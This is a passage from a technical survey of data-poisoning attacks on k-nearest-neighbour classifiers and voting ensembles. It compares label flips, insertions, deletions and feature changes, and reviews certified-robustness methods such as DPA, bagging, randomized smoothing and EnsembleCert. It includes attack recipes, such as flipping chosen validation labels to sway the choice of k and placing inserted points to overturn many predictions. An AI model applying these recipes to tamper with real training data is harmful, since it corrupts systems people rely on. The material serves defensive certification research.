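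The reason is easiest to see when each label has the same chance η of changing to a random other class. With q classes, a classifier whose true accuracy is a has an expected score of

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η / (q − 1).

The expected score increases with the true accuracy a as long as the noise rate η is below (q − 1)/q, where q is the number of classes, so the better classifier still tends to score higher. With two classes and 10% noise, true accuracies of 90% and 88% give expected scores of 82% and 80.4%.

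Noise that depends on the example can break this pattern. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) reports that an image classifier scored 46.5% on validation labels with 40% noise of this kind and 65.8% on the true labels. It warns that model rankings based on such labels may be unreliable.

An attacker can do more with far fewer errors by flipping validation labels on which the candidate values of k disagree. Suppose there are two classes and 1,000 validation examples, and k = 3 gets 900 right while k = 9 gets 895 right. The attacker flips three labels that k = 3 predicts correctly and k = 9 does not. The scores become 897 and 898, so k = 9 is chosen after 0.3% of the validation labels are changed. If the attacker can change only validation labels, r flips can change a lead by at most 2r, so the choice of k is safe when the best value leads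 every other candidate by more than 2r.

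## Comparing label flips with inserted, deleted and altered examples

If exposed labels affect only the vote, the k nearest labels are enough to count the flips an attacker needs. Adding, removing or altering examples can also change which examples vote, so the number of changes an attacker needs also depends on the labels just outside the neighbourhood.

### Four attacks on one neighbourhood

Take the running example again, with two classes and k = 7, and list the twelve nearest labels in order of distance:

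A A B A A B A | B A A B B

The seven labels before the bar vote, and A wins by 5–2. An attacker who wants B to win might relabel A's as B's, insert new B's very close to the input, or delete A's. The attacker might also move existing examples, which means changing their features, and so their distances, while keeping their labels. The table gives the votes for A and B after the best attack of each kind:

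| Number of edits | Flips | Insertions | Deletions | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–2 | 5–2 | 5–2 | 5–2 |
| 1 | 4–3 | 4–3 | 4–3 | 4–3 |
| 2 | 3–4 | 4–3 | 4–3 | 4–3 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 3–4 | 4–3 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 1–6 | 2–5 | 3–4 | 2–5 |

B wins after two flips, three insertions, three moves or four deletions. The first edit has the same effect in every column, but the effect of later edits depends on the order of the labels. The first inserted B pushes out the seventh neighbour, an A. The second pushes out the sixth, a B, so B's vote count stays the same. Deleting an A lets in the eighth example, a B, but the next two deletions let in the ninth and tenth, both A's. Moving a distant B close to the input works like an insertion, and moving an A far away works like a deletion. No combination of two moves is enough for B to win.

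With two classes and an odd k, a quicker way to check these numbers is to count outwards from the input until one class reaches a majority, here four examples. That class wins. The fourth A is at position 5 and the fourth B at position 11. Inserting one, two or three Bs moves the fourth B to position 8, 6 or 3 respectively. Deleting one, two or three As moves the fourth A to position 7, 9 or 10, and deleting a fourth moves it somewhere beyond 12. Flipping an A to a B can move the fourth A farther out and the fourth B closer in. If the attacker flips the two nearest labels, the fourth A is at position 9 and the fourth B at position 6.

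The gap between the attacks can be much wider. Suppose the seven voters, from nearest to farthest, are A A A A B B B, followed by ten A's and then only B's. One flip overturns the prediction. Insertion takes four new B's, because the first three only push out other B's. Deletion takes eleven, because each of the first ten lets in another A. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* notes that ⌈k/2⌉ inserted copies of one point can always overturn a single prediction. There is no such limit on the number of deletions needed. If all seven voters are A's, however, insertion and flipping both take four changes.

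### Why no other edit beats a flip

Flipping labels took the fewest changes in both examples. A short proof shows that this is always true for a single prediction when k, the distance measure and the tie rule are fixed and the attacker can flip any label.

An inserted example changes who votes only if it is among the k nearest, where it replaces the farthest voter. If a voter is deleted, the next nearest example replaces it, and deleting any other example changes nothing. An example that moves out of the k nearest is replaced by another, and one that moves in replaces a voter. Otherwise, moving an example leaves the same examples voting. Each edit therefore replaces at most one voter.

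Replacing one voter cuts A's lead over a rival C by at most two votes, which happens when an A leaves and a C joins. A flip from A to C always cuts it by two. If e edits put C ahead of A, then e flips do so as well. (If A has fewer than e votes, relabelling all of them is enough.)

The radius in Theorem 1 by Jia and colleagues, which is exact for flips, is therefore also exact for an attacker who can mix flips with other edits. It may be too small for an attacker who cannot flip labels. In the running example, the theorem gives a radius of one, which is the true radius for flips. The true radius is two for insertions or moves and three for deletions.

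The comparison depends on what counts as one edit. Jia and colleagues count edits by taking the size of the larger dataset, clean or poisoned, and subtracting the number of examples the two have in common. By this measure a flip counts as one edit, and so does deleting an A and inserting a B in its place. Another common measure counts every example that is in one dataset but not the other. A flip then counts as two edits, since the A version disappears and a B version appears. The two flips in the running example would count as four edits, as many as the four deletions and more than the three insertions. Radii from papers that use different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

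### When other edits can do more

The proof assumes that editing one example leaves the distances from an input to all the other examples unchanged. Many pipelines break this assumption by rescaling features. Suppose a lender divides each applicant's income by the largest income in the file, which is 100,000. If an attacker inserts one applicant with an income of 10 million, every existing difference in income shrinks to a hundredth of its size. Income then hardly affects the distances, and all seven neighbours of an input may change. A label flip cannot do this because it leaves every income unchanged. Fixing the scale in advance or computing it from trusted data prevents the problem.

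Ties in distance can cause a similar problem. Jia and colleagues require that the ranking of clean examples does not depend on the poisoned ones. A program that shuffles the file with a fixed random seed may violate this condition, because adding one row can reorder the whole file. If many examples are equally far from the input, one insertion could replace several voters.

Verifying labels can also reverse the ranking. If an expert has verified all five A's in the running example, flips cannot overturn the prediction, but three inserted B's still can because they push verified examples out of the vote. A defender who pays to check labels should therefore also control who can add examples.

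### Small feature changes and fixed radii

So far, a move could take an example anywhere, but many attackers can make only small changes, such as altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. If an example moves by at most ε, its distance from the input also changes by at most ε, so only examples near the edge of the neighbourhood can enter or leave it. If the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th distances is greater than 2ε, the k nearest neighbours stay the same even if the attacker moves every training example.

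Suppose the twelve examples lie at distances 1 to 12. With ε = 0.4, the same seven examples always vote. With ε = 1.2, the attacker can push the A at distance 7 out to 8.2, so that the B at distance 8 replaces it and the vote becomes 4–3, but further moves don't help the attacker.

When the attacker can move every example, the majority count gives the exact threshold for ε. The worst attack pushes every A outwards by ε and pulls every B inwards by ε. This puts the fourth A at 5 + ε and the fourth B at 11 − ε, so B wins only if ε is greater than 3 (at exactly 3, the two are tied). With ε = 3.5, the attacker can make B win with three moves, pushing the A's at 5 and 7 out to 8.5 and 10.5 and pulling the B at 11 in to 7.5. For this input, the size of the allowed change matters more than the number of examples the attacker can change.

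When a classifier measures distances between features learned by a neural network, ε has to bound the change in those features, which may be large even if the change in pixels is tiny.

In rNN, the radius is fixed, so altering an example can move it into or out of the neighbourhood only if its distance is within ε of the radius. Inserting, deleting or moving one example doesn't change which others vote. Inserting a B into the neighbourhood, deleting an A from it or moving an A out of it therefore cuts the margin by one, whereas flipping an A to B cuts it by two.

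With a radius of 7, the running example again starts at 5–2. Two flips make B win. Three insertions tie the vote at 5–5, and a fourth makes B win under any tie rule. In general, if the margin is g, an attacker limited to insertions, deletions and moves needs g edits if the winner loses ties and g + 1 if it keeps them. Theorem 1 would allow for an attack with about half as many edits, but it is easy to tighten because the exact count depends only on the margin and the tie rule.

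### One inserted point and many predictions

Insertion often needs less access than flipping. Anyone who can upload a file or submit a message can add an example, but changing an existing label requires control of an annotator's account or of the dataset itself. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* gives the example of a face-recognition system that finds the most similar photographs in a database. A person without permission to edit existing records could add manufactured photographs that make the system mistake her for someone else.

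The proof above concerns one prediction and does not carry over to a whole test set, because an attacker can choose a location where one inserted point affects many predictions. Suppose k = 1 and ten test inputs have ten different nearest neighbours, all labelled A. One flip can change only one of these predictions, but one inserted point labelled B changes all ten if some location is closer to each input than that input's current nearest neighbour.

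Suppose each input is surrounded by a ball that reaches as far as its nearest neighbour. A new point labelled B inside the ball becomes the nearest neighbour and changes the prediction, so the best place for one new point is wherever the most balls overlap. The paper proves that finding the best location is NP-hard, even for k = 1 and a single new point. In the proof, the attacker can only insert examples, which have a fixed label but can have any features.

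The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest group of people in a social network in which no two are friends, which is known to be NP-hard. The construction has one dimension and one ball for each person, and a batch of identical balls for each friendship. No point lies in the balls of two friends and also in the ball of their friendship. The batches are so large that the best point must lie in every friendship ball. It can then lie in the balls of several people only if none of them are friends, so it identifies the largest such group.

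Flipping labels at k = 1 is easy by comparison, since the attacker only has to rank the existing examples by the damage each flip would do. The difference comes from the freedom to choose features, and it depends on there being many of them. The paper cites an older algorithm that finds the best point in about nᵈ⁺¹ steps for n points and d features, which is manageable when d is two or three.

NP-hardness gives the defender little protection, because an attacker does not need the best attack. The paper's method adds points greedily, one location at a time. If it finds the best location at each step, it achieves at least 63% of the maximum damage at k = 1, though the guarantee drops to 16% at k = 7. In tests with 10,000 MNIST images and k = 1, each attacker tried to control the predictions for 50 chosen images. Ten inserted points changed more than half of those predictions. Ten label flips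 could have changed at most ten predictions if the 50 images all had different nearest neighbours.

More features make the attack stronger. In tests on artificial data, one new point captured on average 2.7 of ten targets with two features, 5.3 with eight, and all ten with 32. This is probably because the data came from a bell-shaped distribution in every dimension. With 32 features, two random points are typically about 8 units apart, but each is only about 5.7 units from the centre. A new point near the centre can therefore be closer to many targets than their existing neighbours are.

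Reducing the number of features is thus a possible defence. Compressing MNIST from 784 features to 32 made the attack 12% to 26% less effective, depending on the budget, and barely affected accuracy. The same compression worked less well on motion-sensor data, where it reduced the attacker's success by 8% to 11% but raised the classifier's error rate from 8.7% to 11.1%.

### Testing predictions by deleting examples

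A test can also check whether up to n past insertions might have changed a prediction by deleting up to n examples. Li and colleagues' 2023 test uses this idea. It retunes k by cross-validation after each deletion, and it can prove that a prediction is safe or that it is unsafe.

The test begins with a quick check that avoids cross-validation. For each candidate k, it takes the k + n nearest examples and removes n that carry the winning label. If the same label still wins at every candidate k, the test certifies the prediction. Otherwise it uses a binary search, which takes eight steps for n = 180, to find the fewest neighbours that an attacker would have to delete to change the prediction. It then tries sets of deletions that include at least that many neighbours, updating the earlier cross-validation results instead of starting again. If one of these sets changes the prediction, the test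 reports it as falsified and returns the set as evidence.

| Dataset | Training examples | Deletions allowed | Certified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% |

The team's 2022 method could certify that a prediction was robust but could not prove that one was vulnerable. It had already certified 75.0% of the MNIST predictions and 36.0% of those on CIFAR10, so the newer test's gain on these datasets came from finding successful attacks. This is useful because it shows that the remaining CIFAR10 predictions are vulnerable, not just hard to certify. The newer test took an average of 558 seconds per CIFAR10 input, compared with one second for the earlier method.

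The Letter dataset has the worst result, probably because it has 26 classes. Each class has only about 730 training examples, so 190 deletions can remove a quarter of one class.

The candidate values of k in these experiments started at 1. FairKNN therefore could not certify any prediction against label flips, but the deletion test certified three-quarters of the MNIST predictions. The results differ because a prediction can survive many deletions but not a single flip. For example, if k = 1 and the 181 nearest examples all have the same label, deleting any 180 of them leaves the prediction unchanged, but flipping the label of the nearest one changes it.

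Li and colleagues also ran Jia and colleagues' method, which left 38.1% of MNIST predictions and 90.0% of CIFAR10 predictions undecided. The comparison partly reflects different aims, since the older method's bound must hold against flips, which can overturn predictions that survive the same number of deletions.

A falsified prediction means that some set of at most n examples determines the answer, not that anyone has tampered with the data. The user has to judge whether all of those examples could be fake. If k stays the same when they are removed, the proof above also implies that flipping the same number of labels would overturn the prediction.

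### Attackers who change both features and labels

In the vote counts so far, an altered example can either move freely or move only within a simple distance limit. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on the number of corrupted training examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label and the change to the test input. Their attacker cannot insert or delete examples.

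The defence trains thousands of models, each on a random sample of the training data with random noise added, and the models then vote. An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If it is small between the distributions of noisy samples drawn from the clean data and from the poisoned data, the vote cannot change much.

The simplest such measure, total variation distance, shows what a limit on feature changes is worth. Suppose the defender adds bell-shaped noise of size σ to each feature, and the attacker moves each corrupted example by at most ε. The share of models that vote for any label can then change by at most

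Σ P(s) × [2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1], summed over s = 0, 1, 2, …,

where P(s) is the probability that a sample contains s corrupted examples and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 corrupted examples among 10,000, and 100 random draws per model, the limits are:

| Largest feature change | Largest shift in a label's share of the vote |
|---|---|
| ε = σ | 29 points |
| ε = 2σ | 48 points |
| ε = 4σ | 62 points |
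| No limit | 63 points |

By ε = 4σ, the limit on feature changes adds almost nothing to the guarantee. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern on MNIST with σ = 0.5. When the attacker could change each image by at most 1, their method certified predictions against many more corrupted examples than sampling without noise did. At a limit of 2, it had almost no advantage. More noise would help against larger changes, but it would also make the images harder to classify.

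Labels are harder to protect in this way. When the attacker could change labels too, the defence also randomised them, keeping the true label 90% of the time. This beat plain sampling only on datasets with two classes. On a version of MNIST containing only the digits 1 and 7, the defence added heavy noise to both features and labels, and certified some predictions with as much as 3.5% of the training set corrupted. Rose and Oprea explain that a noisy image still contains plenty of information about what it shows, whereas the label is the model's only information about the right answer.

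They also tested backdoor attacks that leave all labels correct and change only the features of training and test images. On the same two digits, their method kept over 45% certified accuracy with 2% of the training images corrupted, while an earlier method that adds noise without sampling had no certified accuracy beyond 0.5%. This is a clear technical improvement but not yet a useful guarantee, because a classifier that always answers "1" would be right about half the time on these data under any attack.

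### Labels and links in graph data

Graph data can be used to compare attacks on labels with attacks on the connections between examples. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, its label is the research topic, and a link joins two papers if one cites the other. Changing a link is a little like moving a training example in kNN, because both change which examples influence a prediction.

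*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* divides either the labels or the links among many models, which then vote. Flipping a label, adding a link or deleting a link uses one unit of the attack budget. Rerouting a link uses two, because it removes one link and adds another. With p models, no prediction can have a certified radius above p/2, so strong guarantees require many models.

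Having many models leaves each with very little data. Dividing the labels of the Cora-ML citation network among 281 models gives each model an average of four labels, though the network has seven topics. Even with 80 models, accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model trained on everything. To remedy this, the paper has each model predict further labels or links from its own share of the data and then train on those predictions, which typically restores accuracy to 70–80%.

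The experiments on Cora-ML used 80 models for labels and 800 for links, so the largest possible radii are 40 flips and 400 link changes. These are almost equal shares of the data, at 4.7% of the 843 training labels and 5.0% of the 7,981 links. The tenfold difference in radius reflects the number of links more than how well the method protects them.

A link certificate is useful only where it guarantees higher accuracy than a model that ignores links and uses only each node's own features, since no link attack can affect such a model. This model achieves 74% accuracy on Cora-ML and 73% on PubMed, a larger network of medical papers, so the range in which a link certificate is useful is narrow. Labels have no comparable baseline, because a model that ignored them would have nothing to learn from.

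Protecting labels and links together is harder still. The smaller networks have only enough data for about ten models, and the certificates give almost no protection against even one changed label or link. PubMed is large enough for 250 models and gives better results.

### What a defender can see

The attacks also leave different traces. A flipped label may stand out because similar examples have another label. Inserted points increase the size of the dataset, and several copies of the same point are easy to spot unless the attacker varies them slightly. Deletions leave nothing to inspect, so a defender needs a backup or a record of the dataset's earlier contents. A feature change can be the hardest to notice by inspecting the data. If a dataset stores links to images, the owner of a website that hosts one can replace it with a subtly altered version, and its label will still look correct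 to anyone who checks.

The effects on the vote in this table assume two classes and an edit in the attacker's favour:

| Attack | Access needed | Cut in the winner's lead | Visible traces | Available guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Edit or supply labels for existing examples | 2 in kNN and rNN | A label that disagrees with similar examples | Exact count for fixed k |
| Insertion | Add examples | 0 or 2 in kNN, 1 in rNN | Extra examples, perhaps near-copies | Exact count for one prediction at fixed k; the best attack on many predictions is NP-hard to find |
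| Deletion | Remove examples | 0 or 2 in kNN, 1 in rNN | None without an earlier copy or record | Exact count for fixed k; the test by Li and colleagues when k is retuned |
| Feature change | Edit features of existing examples | 0 or 2 in kNN, 0 or 1 in rNN | Possibly none, since labels can look correct | Full safety in kNN if the gap at the edge exceeds 2ε; bounds from Rose and Oprea for votes among trained models |

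## When the voters are trained models

A majority vote can also combine the predictions of many trained models, called base classifiers. Each model learns from a different part or version of the training data, and its prediction counts as one vote. Flipping a neighbour's label in kNN changes a vote directly, but in an ensemble of models, a flip changes a vote only if a model trained on that label then makes a different prediction. The number of flips an attacker needs therefore depends on how many models each label helps to train and how many flips it takes to change one model's prediction.

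### Splitting the labels among models

The simplest way to limit the reach of a flip is to use each label in only one model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this with a method called SS-DPA, which they designed for label flips:

1. Sort the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels.
2. Deal the sorted images out in turn to N parts, so that flipping a label never moves an image to another part.
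3. Learn features from all the images without using any labels.
4. Train one model on each part, using the shared features and only that part's labels.
5. Classify a new input by a majority vote of the N models, giving ties to the class with the smaller number.

Training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds and a fixed order of examples, or retraining on the same data could change a vote.

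Flipping r labels changes the training data of at most r models, so at most r votes change. The margin argument for kNN then applies. After adding one vote to every class that would win a tie against the winner, A, the certified radius is half of A's remaining lead over its closest rival, rounded down. This radius is exact for kNN but only a lower bound here, because a model may keep its prediction after one of its labels changes.

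As with the graph ensembles, the radius cannot exceed N/2, so a large one needs many models with few labels each. The last column below gives the number of flips at which certified accuracy, computed input by input, falls to 50%:

| Data | Models | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
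| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With 50 models on CIFAR10, the median is at its maximum of 25, so only more models could raise it. The models can work with so few labels because the features come from the whole image collection. Levine and Feizi's general method, DPA, trains each model only on its own part of the data, and 50 models reach just 70.2% accuracy on CIFAR10.

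Levine and Feizi also tried the extreme case of one label per model, on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. They sorted the images into two clusters without using labels. Each model votes for its own label if the test image is in the same cluster as its training image, and for the other label if not. The ensemble is 95.5% accurate, and no set of 5,952 label flips (45.8% of the labels) changes any of its predictions. This works because the two clusters match the two digits almost perfectly. It would fail on classes that do not form such clear clusters.

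### When one example reaches several models

DPA also covers inserted, deleted and altered examples. It uses a hash function to assign each example to a part, so an inserted or deleted example affects one model. Altering an example can change its hash and move it to another part, so that one model loses the original and another gains the altered version. DPA therefore counts an alteration, including a label flip, as two changes.

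A flip can affect two models only if the hash depends on the label. Levine and Feizi's hash adds up the pixel values and ignores the label, so a flipped example stays in the same partition and affects one model. If an attacker only flips labels, their DPA ensembles can therefore withstand about twice as many flips as the general certificate implies.

In bagging, each model trains on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the full dataset, so one example can help train many models. If 1,000 models each draw 300 of 50,000 examples, each example helps train about six models on average, and about one example in 50 helps train twelve or more.

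Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, certify the vote that would result from infinitely many such models. If the attacker alters r of n examples, a sample of s draws avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/n)ˢ. At most the remaining share of votes can change, so A still wins if its lead over the runner-up, as a share of all votes, is more than

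2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)ˢ],

apart from tiny rounding terms. On MNIST, with 60,000 examples, 100 draws per model and 100 altered examples, up to 15.4% of votes can change, so A needs a lead of at least 31 percentage points. Enough predictions have such a lead to give a certified accuracy of 91.1%. This guarantee is statistical, because the vote shares are estimates from 1,000 trained models.

The bound depends on the type of edit. With the same settings and a lead of 50 points, a prediction is safe against 172 alterations, 243 insertions or 414 deletions. Label flips count as alterations, and the bound is the same whether or not the attacker also changes the features. No better bound is possible without assumptions about how the models learn. A designer can improve the guarantee by changing the sampling. Chen and colleagues replace the random draws with a fixed, hash-based selection that limits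 how many models each example can influence.

### Voting over randomly flipped labels

Randomized smoothing gives every model all the examples but adds noise to their labels. In the two-class version by Rosenfeld and colleagues, each model trains on a copy of the data in which each label is flipped with probability q. The attacker's flips are hard to distinguish from this noise, so they cannot change the vote by much.

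If two lists of labels differ in r places, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their noisy versions, a measure of how easily one can tell them apart, is r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). A class with a share p of the votes, where p is more than a half, keeps its majority if this divergence is at most −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The prediction is therefore safe for every r up to

ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))].

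With 99% of the votes, the radius is 19 at q = 0.4 and zero at q = 0.1. More noise gives a larger radius for a given vote share, but it also makes the models worse and their votes less unanimous.

Large radii require nearly unanimous votes. Certifying 100 flips at q = 0.1 requires the share of dissenting votes to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴. That share is too small to establish by training models and counting their votes, so Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a bound instead. Their base classifier is a linear model fitted by least squares, whose output for a given input is a weighted sum of the training labels. They bound the share of dissenting votes with a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random terms strays far from its average. A calculation that takes more computation certifies about twice as many flips from the same vote share.

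On CIFAR10, the multi-class version certifies half of the test images as correct against 175 label flips. In another test, with 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, 23 flips or fewer were enough to change more than 99% of an undefended classifier's predictions. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips.

In these experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues set the regularisation strength with a formula that uses the training labels, so flipping a label slightly changes the weights that the proof treats as fixed. The effect is probably small, but a strict certificate requires choosing the strength in advance, just as it requires choosing k in advance for kNN.

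### Counting the flips each model needs

SS-DPA assumes that one flip is enough to change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* replaces this assumption with a count of the flips needed to change each model's vote. It combines these counts using a method called EnsembleCert.

Suppose five models vote 3–2 for A over B, and changing the votes of the three A models takes 4, 6 and 9 label flips respectively. The ensemble tolerates three flips, because the attacker has to change at least one A vote and that takes at least four. The older bound halves the one-vote lead and rounds down, which gives a radius of zero.

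With two classes, the attacker simply starts with the cheapest models. With more classes, the attacker must also decide which class each model should vote for. Let ρ(i, c) be the fewest flips that make model i vote for class c, with ρ(i, c) = 0 for its current vote. Let v(i, c) be 1 if model i votes for c after the attack and 0 otherwise. To make a chosen class t win, the attacker minimises

Σ ρ(i, c) × v(i, c), summed over all models and classes,

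subject to two conditions: each model casts exactly one vote, and t beats every other class under the tie rule. The certified radius is one less than the smallest answer over all t other than the current winner A.

The numbers of flips needed to change each model's vote can be added together because no label belongs to two parts of the training set. In bagging, one flip could bring several models closer to changing their votes, so this sum would overestimate the total number of flips needed.

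Solving this integer program directly could take exponential time. EnsembleCert simplifies it by requiring t to beat only A. This can make the answer too low for a particular t, but the smallest answer over all t does not change, for the same reason as in kNN.

Each model now offers the attacker only a few useful choices:

- leave its vote alone, at no cost,
- change its vote to t, which reduces A's lead over t by two if the model voted for A and by one if it voted for a third class, or
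- if it voted for A, change its vote to whichever class is cheapest, which reduces the lead by at least one.

This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which one picks a single item from each group to reach a target at the lowest cost. Let best(i, g) be the fewest flips with which the first i models can reduce the lead by g. Then

best(i, g) = the smallest value of best(i − 1, g − reduction) + cost, over the choices for model i.

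The table of values has about N rows and N columns, so the work grows with N² for each class.

Take seven models, with A winning ties:

| Model | Current vote | Flips to make it vote B | Flips to make it vote C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | A | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | C | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | C | 6 | 0 |

A has four votes, C has two and B has one. The older bound gives a radius of one. To put C ahead, the attacker must reduce A's lead by three. The way that needs the fewest flips is to make models 1 and 2 vote for B and model 5 vote for C, which takes 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 flips. Putting B ahead takes only seven flips. The attacker switches models 1 and 2 to B, which leaves B with three votes and A and C with two each. The smallest successful attack therefore elects B, the class that started with the fewest votes, and the radius is six.

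### Counting flips inside a wide network

EnsembleCert needs the values ρ(i, c), which are hard to find for an ordinary neural network. The companion method, ScaLabelCert, uses the theoretical result that training an infinitely wide network with certain loss functions is equivalent to fitting a simpler model, called a kernel method. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two examples, and here it depends on the network's architecture.

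With a regularised squared-error loss, the equivalent model is kernel regression. Its score for each class is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights do not depend on the labels. With a soft-margin loss, the equivalent model is an SVM, whose weights normally do depend on the labels. ScaLabelCert avoids this by keeping the SVM's penalty for training errors, C, small. If K(i, j) is the similarity of training examples i and j, and

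C × Σ |K(i, j)| ≤ 1, summed over j, for every i,

then every training example gets the maximum weight, C, whatever the labels are. The SVM becomes a vote weighted by each example's similarity to the test input. The largest-first count for weighted votes then gives the exact radius of a single network. With more than two classes, EnsembleCert uses lower and upper bounds on the cost of forcing a particular class. In the experiments, the resulting bounds on the ensemble's radius were nearly always the same.

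These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has width w, its outputs differ from the SVM's by order (ln w)/√w, with probability approaching one as w grows. A finite network could therefore predict a different class from the SVM when two classes have similar scores.

The networks were also very simple. For CIFAR10, the paper used a single hidden layer with no non-linear activation, which can only compute linear functions of its inputs. Those inputs came from a deep network trained without labels, and the certificate treats them as fixed. EnsembleCert can also use costs from other methods, including one for finite-width networks, but that method was so slow that the paper tested it on only a few partitions.

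### Ten partitions against a thousand

On CIFAR10, EnsembleCert with kernel regression certified a median of 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. The paper reports an improvement of up to 26.5% with a hundredth as many models. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200.

Both results used strong regularisation, which limits how much a few labels can influence a model. A strongly regularised model trained on 5,000 labels can withstand many flips, but splitting the data into parts of 50 labels removes much of that resistance. Adding voters helps when regularisation is weak, because a few flips can then change even a model trained on plenty of data. On CIFAR10 with the weakest regularisation, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions. The trend reversed at a regularisation strength between 1 and 5, and the headline result used 100.

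The comparison shows that ten partitions can be better than a thousand for the same type of model, but it does not give the best known certificate for CIFAR10. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models, which used a different classifier on the same kind of features, had a median of 392 flips. That median covers all test images, whereas the 2026 medians cover only correctly classified ones, which makes the 2026 results look slightly better.

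The new method has a clearer advantage against large attacks. SS-DPA with 1,000 models cannot certify anything beyond 500 flips. ScaLabelCert, applied to a single SVM trained on all 50,000 CIFAR10 labels, certified some predictions at 1,000 flips. In the paper's tests, single models generally had much higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same model type. Partitioning guarantees that each flip affects only one model, but it leaves each model with less data to outweigh the flip.

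### Comparison with nearest neighbours

Before EnsembleCert, kNN and rNN had stronger certificates than ensembles in the main published comparison. In their 2022 conference paper on nearest neighbours, Jia and colleagues tuned kNN, rNN, bagging and DPA to similar accuracy without an attack, then compared their certified accuracy. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, rNN's was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than DPA's.

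Their two reasons were that a poisoned example changes at most one vote in kNN or rNN but can affect several models in an ensemble, and that rNN also benefits from joint certification.

The first reason does not apply to SS-DPA under label flips, where each flip affects only one model. The comparison allowed any kind of poisoning and did not include SS-DPA. DPA also could not certify anything at this budget. It had 2,500 models, and 1,000 altered examples can affect 2,000 of them, more than the 1,250 that even a unanimous vote could tolerate. DPA's certified accuracy was therefore zero, which means rNN's was 40.8% and bagging's was 17.9%.

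The number of voters also favoured kNN, which used 5,000 neighbours. Adding a neighbour to the vote requires no training, while adding a model to an ensemble does. Features mattered a great deal too. On CIFAR10 with 500 poisoned examples, switching to features from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, raised kNN's certified accuracy by 43.0 points. (This assumes that nobody had poisoned CLIP's own training data.)

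EnsembleCert can certify an ensemble against more flips than half its number of voters, because changing one vote can take many flips. It cannot do this for kNN, where changing a neighbour's vote always takes exactly one flip. The 2026 experiments did not include kNN, so they do not show which method certifies more flips when both use the same features. The single SVM that outperformed its own ensembles is a weighted vote among all the training examples, which makes it closer to kNN than to partitioning.

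### A single linear classifier

ScaLabelCert can count flips quickly because it uses an exact description of how the model learns from its labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who knows only that the victim will train some linear classifier. They define robustness as the fewest flips after which at least one linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test input the attacker's chosen label. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

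In their most striking example, from a dataset of handwritten digits, changing two of about 1,400 training labels from 0 to 4 allows a linear classifier to fit the data and label a particular 0 as a 4. Ordinary training would not necessarily produce that classifier. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels their method selected for each test digit and trained new classifiers, the digit received the chosen label only 17% of the time on average.

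The definition can also make a classifier look safer than it is. It requires the model to fit the flipped labels perfectly, but ordinary training tolerates errors, so a real attack may need fewer flips. On one set of film reviews, Gupta and colleagues' method flipped an average of 1,758 labels per test input. An earlier method, which uses knowledge of the victim's model and loss function, averaged 67 flips and produced the desired prediction 61% of the time.

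For larger datasets, Gupta and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound on the number of flips needed. For the lower bound, they split the data into parts, find the fewest flips needed in each part and add them up. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the chosen label, train a classifier and count the original labels it gets wrong. The bounds are often far apart. On census data with about 80,000 training examples, they average 87 and 2,542 flips.

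## Choosing k, checking labels and reporting the result

The analyst's main decision for a kNN classifier is k, the number of neighbours that vote. A larger k can withstand more flipped labels, but the extra neighbours are farther from the input and less likely to belong to its class.

### The trade-off in k

With two classes, a unanimous vote has a certified radius of 2 at k = 5 and 50 at k = 101.

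Votes are rarely unanimous at a large k, however. Suppose an input sits in a cluster of m examples from its own class, A, and every example beyond the cluster is a B. The margin is k until the cluster runs out, and 2m − k after that. The table compares a cluster of 30 with a cluster of 400:

| k | Vote, cluster of 30 | Radius, cluster of 30 | Radius, cluster of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5–0 | 2 | 2 |
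| 29 | 29–0 | 14 | 14 |
| 45 | 30–15 | 7 | 22 |
| 59 | 30–29 | 0 | 29 |
| 61 | 30–31 | Wrong prediction | 30 |
| 101 | 30–71 | Wrong prediction | 50 |

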